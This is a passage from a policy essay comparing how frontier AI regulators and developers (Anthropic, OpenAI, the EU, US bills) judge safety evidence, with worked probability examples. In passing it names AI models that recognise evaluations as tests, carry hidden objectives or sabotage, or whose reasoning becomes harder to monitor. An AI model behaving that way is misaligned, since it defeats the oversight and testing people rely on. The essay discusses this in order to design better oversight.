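Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, applied the change to safeguards as well as tests. Earlier versions had listed the controls a developer would need at future levels of capability. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could help novices produce biological weapons, the developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

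The same rewrite weakened a commitment for an unrelated reason. The old policy promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one presents the strong arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise that Anthropic will follow them alone, because a careful developer that stopped might leave AI development to careless ones. This argument about competition would apply equally to a policy with a fixed list of tests, so it does not support open judgement about evidence.

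Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model it covers, the report must describe:

- the ways in which the model might cause a catastrophe
- the results of capability and alignment evaluations, and other evidence the company considered
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it

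This rule requires a minimum of evidence and leaves much of the rest to free evaluation. The report must contain evaluations, but the policy does not specify which ones, how reliable they must be or what results would be good enough. The report could include Exhibit C, the interpretability finding, as part of an alignment evaluation. Once models can automate AI research, the company also plans assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability, but it has not defined "meaningfully".

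In a Risk Report, the company can also acknowledge that a model is dangerous in absolute terms but defend releasing it because rival models pose similar risks. A safety case cannot support that conclusion, because evidence about competitors is relevant to the release decision but does not show that the model is safe. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

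Anthropic's policy generally supports outside review but requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, although the trust can demand a review at any time. To cross the threshold, the model must be able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have caused the pace of progress to double.

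Anthropic sets stricter conditions for reviewers, who must know how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in the company and be free to publish criticism. They get the report within a week of its submission to the board and are asked to comment within 30 days, so their findings may arrive after the company has decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, but it does not yet require this.

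### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The guidelines apply safety cases to training, which partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model.

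OpenAI does not claim that its documents are safety cases yet. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Because safety cases are only a goal, a document could fall well short of one and still meet the guidelines.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. The company must document how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each of them can veto the training run.

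The veto works like a higher standard of proof. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of passing an unsafe run. A majority vote would let it through 22 per cent of the time, but requiring all three to agree would cut that to 2.7 per cent. Real reviewers who work for the same company and read the same file will share many mistakes, so the benefit will be smaller. The dissenting report may help more, because it changes what the reviewers read.

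Some of the other guidelines are fixed rules. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run must pause automatically. To keep its logs reliable, the company must record the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

It is unclear how far the law could hold OpenAI to the September guidelines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published in May, explains how the company complies with California's law and the European code. It covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally, so a safety case for a training run seems to fall mostly outside it. California could fine OpenAI for breaking the September guidelines if the company wrote them into the framework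 it publishes under SB 53.

### Objections to flexible policies

In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and many other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

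This objection is mainly about who decides, and a law could address it without prescribing any kind of evidence, as Britain's offshore safety rules do. Anthropic concedes much of the point, writing that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that third parties should ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate.

But flexibility and self-assessment each worsen the other's problems. Anyone who knew the dates could see that Anthropic's evaluations were three days late under its first policy. An outsider could show a breach of the current policy only by showing that an argument the company considers strong is weak, probably without seeing all the evidence. Fixed rules expose trivial breaches as well as serious ones, and a company that wants trust may have to accept some embarrassment over the trivial ones.

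Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, saying that the definition had proved difficult to put into practice. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would be much slower without AI, provided the overall pace has not doubled. Some revision is inevitable when nobody has measured such a thing before, but it is uncomfortable for a developer to redefine a limit while its own models are approaching it.

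In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its model had reached an earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One of these was the staff survey that METR later criticised. To its credit, the company had promised not to rely on such assessments alone and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But the episode supports the critics' point that where tests could not settle the question, the developer relied on the judgement of its own employees.

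Internal review also depends on staff who feel able to disagree. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they ask for clear internal procedures and close work with outside experts. They give one side of a dispute, but their concern bears directly on the September guidelines, because a dissenting report is of little use if its author fears the consequences of dissenting.

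### The regimes compared

No regime in the table is known to give any kind of evidence a fixed weight.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Least evidence required | Standard for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests. Signatories also owe a model report and usually outside tests | Signatories set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk |
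| California, SB 53 | In force | A published framework, summaries of risk assessments and whatever the framework promises | None set by the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, with a more detailed framework | Similar to California |
| Illinois | Enacted | Disclosure, a safety framework and incident reports | None in AEI's summary |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised | Examination by independent verifiers | No binding federal standard |
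| MONITOR Act | Bill | Examination by independent verifiers | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Standards the government would set |
| Britain | No frontier AI law | None | None |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Voluntary | Evaluations and a risk analysis in each Risk Report | The company's own judgement of risks and benefits |
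| OpenAI's training guidelines | Voluntary, being put into practice | Structured safety documentation and a dissenting report | Any senior reviewer can veto |

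## Which approach fits which regulator, and how they can be combined

A list of acceptable evidence takes a lot of work to write but saves work each time an assessor uses it. Whether it is worth writing therefore depends partly on how many safety cases the regulator expects. Kaplow (1992) made this comparison for law in general in *Rules Versus Standards*.

### What a list costs

Kaplow compares rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, with standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably, whose content a court sets afterwards. A rule takes more effort to create, but a standard takes more effort to use, because people have to work out what it requires of them and a judge then has to do so again. In this sense, a closed list of evidence is a rule and free evaluation is a standard.

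Some invented figures show how the number of cases matters. Suppose a list of admissible evidence takes 3,000 days of expert work to write, while general guidance for open judgement takes 200. Suppose also that each case takes the regulator and the developer a combined 50 days with a list and 150 without one.

| | Ten cases a year | A thousand cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost with a list | 3,500 days | 53,000 days |
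| First-year cost with open judgement | 1,700 days | 150,200 days |
| Time before the list repays the extra cost of writing it | 2.8 years | About ten days |

It takes 28 cases for the list to save as many days as it took to write, provided it stays useful that long. Suppose the regulator has to rewrite it from scratch every nine months, about as long as optimism about visible reasoning took to fade. A regulator with ten cases a year would then save 750 days with each version but spend an extra 2,800 writing it, and would need about 37 cases a year to break even. If each revision after the first version took only 500 days, the regulator with ten cases a year would save time overall, but only after about seven years.

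A frontier AI regulator would handle much closer to ten cases than a thousand. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would cover only "a handful" of developers. If a dozen companies each released three major models a year, the regulator would have 36 cases a year. On these figures, neither approach would be clearly cheaper.

These figures leave out mistakes, which matter more. Suppose an outdated list leads a regulator to approve one extra dangerous model in every 10,000 cases, and each such mistake does harm equivalent to losing ten million days of expert work. The list then adds 1,000 days of expected harm per case, ten times the expert work it saves. Regulators of frontier AI should choose based on administrative work only when the two approaches are about equally accurate.

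Kaplow also argues that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to comply, whereas some will guess wrongly what a standard requires. A good list of admissible evidence would therefore lead more developers to run the right tests from the start, but they would follow a bad list just as closely.

Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. The complaint that a list treats different models alike is about detail, so a longer list could answer it. But a longer list would worsen the timing problem raised by the complaint that nobody yet knows which methods work.

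### The argument for fixed categories

Fixed categories have most to offer where people have reason to distrust the regulator. The argument has four premises:

1. Assessors know less than the developer, and the developer or the government may put pressure on them.
2. Developers need to know months ahead what evidence to produce.
3. Two developers with equally good evidence should get the same decision.
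4. A published list handles these problems better than case-by-case judgement.

The worry about assessors is well supported. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act relies unusually heavily on self-regulation compared with earlier European product law, and that its standards and code of practice leave companies considerable discretion. A developer also knows what a better test would cost, while the regulator mostly has to guess, so under open judgement the developer can claim that the test is too expensive.

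The worry about assessors still favours a list, even though a weak regulator may write a weak one. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which compares specific rules with broad principles for frontier AI, points out that early American nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators have no such head start, but they can write a list in public with help from university experts. Under open judgment, they would have to resist pressure again in every confidential case.

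Companies also need to know in advance what a regulator will accept. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria", which leaves a company unable to know what to fix. A fixed list of admissible evidence would give companies notice, but so would early meetings like the FDA's. *From Principles to Rules* adds that a long list of technical requirements can be expensive to check against, while companies may find some broad principles easy to follow.

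Equal treatment is the least convincing of the premises, because developers have a better claim to equally accurate decisions than to identical requirements. A rule requiring six months of red-teaming is harder for a company with 50 staff to meet than for one with 5,000. The same test may also be good evidence about one model and poor evidence about another that can distinguish the test from real use.

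A fixed list handles these problems better only while the listed evidence remains a reliable sign of safety, and a weak regulator is the least likely to notice when it no longer is. The argument for a list is therefore strong for a body that approves thousands of similar car parts with well-understood tests. A weak regulator of frontier AI would be unsafe with either approach, and hiring better staff would probably help it more than changing its rule of evidence.

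### The argument for open judgement

By contrast, a regulator with few applicants has reason to prefer open expert judgment. It can study each case closely, methods change faster than it could revise a list of admissible evidence, and the systems differ too much for one list to suit them all.

On the figures above, using open judgement in ten cases a year takes 1,000 more staff days than using an existing list. That is about five full-time people, which is affordable. But when there are few applicants, each is powerful and its staff get to know the assessors well, which could weaken the assessors' independence. ARI would reduce this risk by rotating assessors and restricting moves between the regulator and the companies. Developers also have fewer past decisions from which to learn what evidence is enough.

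Fast change is a better reason for open judgement. According to *From Principles to Rules*, detailed requirements in American nuclear regulation failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, yet critics considered them too burdensome, and from the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. But open judgement can also go out of date. An assessor who learned in 2025 that visible reasoning was good evidence may go on believing it after it stops being true, and nobody outside would see the mistake.

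The claim that AI systems differ too much for a single standard comes mainly from work on AI products. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts equipment failures. Most of the risk depends on how operators read its warnings, how maintenance schedules change, and whether false alarms lead people to ignore it. No general AI standard could cover all of that, so the paper proposes general standards that name families of methods and kinds of evidence, and separate profiles that add the details for uses such as automated driving.

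This is less of a problem for a regulator of frontier models. There are only a few models, developers build them in broadly similar ways, and their main dangers are much the same. One set of capability evaluations could cover most of them, with additions for models that have unusual tools or access.

The strongest reason for open judgement in frontier AI is therefore the speed of change, but some methods change faster than others. *From Principles to Rules* recommends choosing how specific to be for each requirement rather than for a whole regime. A requirement can be specific where people understand the risk and know what would reduce it. By that test, a regulator could specify a good deal about exhibit A, the capability evaluations, but very little about exhibit C, the interpretability finding.

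Developers' incentives complicate this advice, because the paper also favours specific rules where a company's interests differ greatly from the public's, and that reason would apply to both exhibits. If nobody knows enough to write such a rule, the paper's alternative is close oversight of how companies apply the broad principle. For C, that would mean the regulator checking the method itself.

The same paper proposes leaving the details to whoever has the expertise, the right incentives and the ability to update them quickly. Legislation usually takes the longest to change, so a statute could require developers to submit evaluations and leave the choice of methods to the regulator.

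### A fixed minimum, with everything else admitted

A regulator can require certain evidence and still consider anything else a developer submits. This combines open admission with a minimum-evidence rule, the kind of rule Damaška thinks modern courts might still use. Developers can use new methods in a safety case without a change to the rule, but they cannot leave out the required evidence. The rule should name that evidence, because a rule that only requires a certain number of kinds of evidence becomes easier to satisfy as more kinds are accepted, as happened in Indonesia.

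The minimum could also depend on what the developer wants to conclude. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope, the material needed to evaluate it and the remaining uncertainty. A claim would get full support if outsiders could rerun the test from public material, and qualified support if only their confidential panel could check it. If a regulator did the same, a developer could report from its own logs that a model failed 200 tasks, but it would have to let someone else rerun the tests to claim that the model was below a danger threshold. Reviewers of research papers have to accept that some material will stay secret, but a regulator with legal powers can insist on seeing it.

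A regulator can also fix the required result and leave the evidence open. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public, through regulators, set an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk category of AI, modeled on aviation's figure of one in a billion. Developers would then have to show that their systems meet that rate, however they built them.

A publicly set risk limit would stop each company from choosing its own, as signatories of the European code now do, but assessors would still have to decide which demonstrations of compliance to believe. By the rule of thumb used for the Nimrod's flying record, showing by testing alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without a failure.

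### A list that excludes nothing

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that meets official European standards has a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding legal duties. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their method is good enough. Britain's workplace codes work similarly, and an AI regulator could give this status to a whole list of methods.

Even when a regulator accepts unlisted methods, developers may all keep to the list. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes Gornet and Maxwell's observation that in other areas of European product safety, the presumption of conformity "renders any other means of achieving compliance more costly and time-consuming". If a listed test takes 50 days and a better, unlisted one takes 150, most developers will choose the listed one. The first company to justify a new method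 also pays for work that its competitors can then use for free. The regulator could address both problems by paying to validate promising methods itself.

The presumption should cover only the evaluation method. A developer that runs a listed evaluation properly should not have to defend the choice of test, but the assessor should still decide how much the result proves. Evidence of any kind should be able to defeat the presumption, including a sign that the model detected it was being tested. ARI rejects every "safe harbor" or presumption against liability for developers who pass an examination. A presumption about methods is compatible with that position because it would not protect anyone from a lawsuit.

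### Testing new methods and retiring old ones

An unlisted method needs a reliability test, and the regulator has to decide how many trials are enough. In the running example, C needs a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If 95 per cent of safe models get a clean result, C's method must find at least 40 per cent of hidden objectives to reach that ratio.

Suppose researchers try the method on ten models with planted objectives and it finds the objective in six. With so few trials, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it finds at least 30 per cent of such objectives, which is too low to pass. If it finds 29 of 50, that lower bound rises to about 45 per cent, and the method passes. The regulator should choose models whose objectives red teams have already missed, so that C gets credit only for what it adds to B.

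Methods already on the list need the same test, perhaps once a year. Their entries should expire automatically without it, because a regulator that must decide to remove a familiar method will be tempted to wait. If a required method expires and has no replacement, the assessor should refuse general release or allow only a limited release, because losing a method does not make the model safer.

Publishing written reasons can make individual decisions work more like rules. An assessor who discounts a red-team report because it overlaps with the capability evaluations would publish that reasoning without the dangerous details. The next developer could then cite the decision or arrange a red team that tests different things. With only a few dozen cases a year, such decisions will accumulate slowly. They can also preserve mistakes, as American rulings on bite-mark evidence did, so a decision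 that relies on a method should stop serving as precedent when the method's entry expires.

### Making developers' choices visible

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) thinks it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it under the relevant entry. They could still decide as they liked, but the Office could compare their decisions and question the outliers.

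One of her examples concerns exhibit A. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a task in a capability evaluation, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes, which risks overstating the danger rather than missing it.

How testers count refusals can greatly change a result. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 50. Its score is 70 per cent if refusals count as successes, 40 per cent if they are left out, and 20 per cent if they count as failures. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible and acknowledges that the company partly disclosed it. She objects that the document does not distinguish it from a purely technical decision.

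Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra with the model's own alignment as the main safeguard, even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better measurements could show how much monitoring had weakened, but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The taxonomy would suit a regulator that does not yet know enough to write rules. A developer could still disclose a bad choice and go ahead, and a choice that fits no entry might stay hidden, as might evidence that fits no category on a closed list. The taxonomy may be most useful as preparation for writing rules. If the Office saw that five developers treated refusals in five different ways, it could require one treatment or ask for the score under each.

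### Justifying methods against a minimum

ARI's blueprint would go further and set binding minimum standards. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. For each area, the developer would have to describe its evaluations, explain why they are sufficient, and set thresholds at which it must respond. Only the government would judge whether the framework was adequate, though private verifiers might eventually help check that the developer followed it.

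The regulator would revise the minimum standards periodically and never let them fall below a level already set. ARI would still allow technical requirements to be relaxed as safety science advances, so long as the public's margin of safety does not shrink. Without that exception, the rule could keep a useless test in force. With it, the regulator could retire a test that no longer works, though developers and critics would probably argue about whether its replacement was as protective. The law would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

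To show how the parts fit together, ARI also published a fictional account of a year at a company called Unicorn AI. Unicorn's cyber evaluation places a new model just below a danger threshold. Government evaluators test a version without the usual safeguards, using tools that Unicorn doesn't have, and find that it crosses the threshold. Unicorn's own framework then requires it to halt internal deployment, and the company agrees to better testing. In the next round of standards, the regulator sets a minimum method for drawing out a model's cyber abilities, and every developer has 60 days to adopt it.

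This is an attractive way to make rules, since a real dispute shows what the rule needs to cover. The story is fiction written by the proposal's supporters, so it illustrates the design but doesn't test it. It is also worrying that Unicorn may go ahead if the evaluators find nothing within 30 days. ARI reasons that a check without a deadline would amount to an indefinite hold. But in a safety case the developer has to show that the system is safe, and 30 days without a finding may mean only that the evaluators were short of time. A deadline for the regulator to give a reasoned answer would be safer than automatic permission.

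### A combined rule applied to the four exhibits

Suppose a regulator adopts all of these parts. It lists capability evaluations as an adequate method, requires an outside red-team report, tests unlisted methods, and publishes its reasons. The assessor again starts from even odds, and the standard of proof for general release is 95 per cent.

| Exhibit | Treatment | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
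| A, capability evaluations | Listed method, retested within the past year, with every run reported | 4 |
| B, outside red-team report | Required whatever it found, then weighed freely. The assessor lowers its ratio from 3 to 2 because it overlaps with A | 2 |
| C, interpretability finding | Unlisted, but its method found 29 of 50 planted objectives that red teams had missed | 1.7, a cautious figure based on finding 45 per cent |
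| D, expert's opinion | Admitted, but it rests on the other three exhibits | 1 |

The odds are 4 × 2 × 1.7, or 13.6 to 1, which is a probability of 93 per cent. The assessor refuses general release but can grant a limited permit for a few hundred vetted users, which required only 80 per cent in the earlier example. The assessor explains in the written decision that further independent evidence with a ratio of about 1.4 would be enough for general release. If the regulator had used a closed list without C, the developer would have had less reason to improve its interpretability work. With unguided open judgement, an enthusiastic assessor might have given C a ratio of 5 and approved the model.

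The decision could still be wrong if the model often recognised the evaluations as tests. A's ratio might then be 1.7 and B might add nothing, which would make the odds about 2.9 to 1, a probability of 74 per cent and too low even for the limited permit. Annual retesting would not reveal this if the models used for it were worse than the new one at recognising tests. C has a similar weakness, because a real hidden objective may be harder to find than any that researchers have planted.

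The result still depends on the starting odds. An assessor who began at 4 to 1 against safety would end at 77 per cent and refuse the limited permit as well. Publishing a common starting point would make assessors more consistent, but a poor choice could lead them all to the same error.

At a more realistic standard of proof, 99.9 per cent, the evidence would have to raise the odds to 999 to 1, and this file falls far short. The regulator would have to refuse general release to almost everyone, and would come under pressure to inflate the ratios or lower the standard.

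The combined rule takes a lot of work. Someone has to build the test models, keep the register of runs, renew the list and write decisions that outsiders can follow. Developers would lobby hardest to renew a failing method when it was the only one most of them could pass. A regulator with few applicants and strong technical staff might manage all this. A weaker one could begin by requiring developers to report every run and submit an outside red-team report, preferably from a team the regulator chooses, because both requirements are fairly easy to check.
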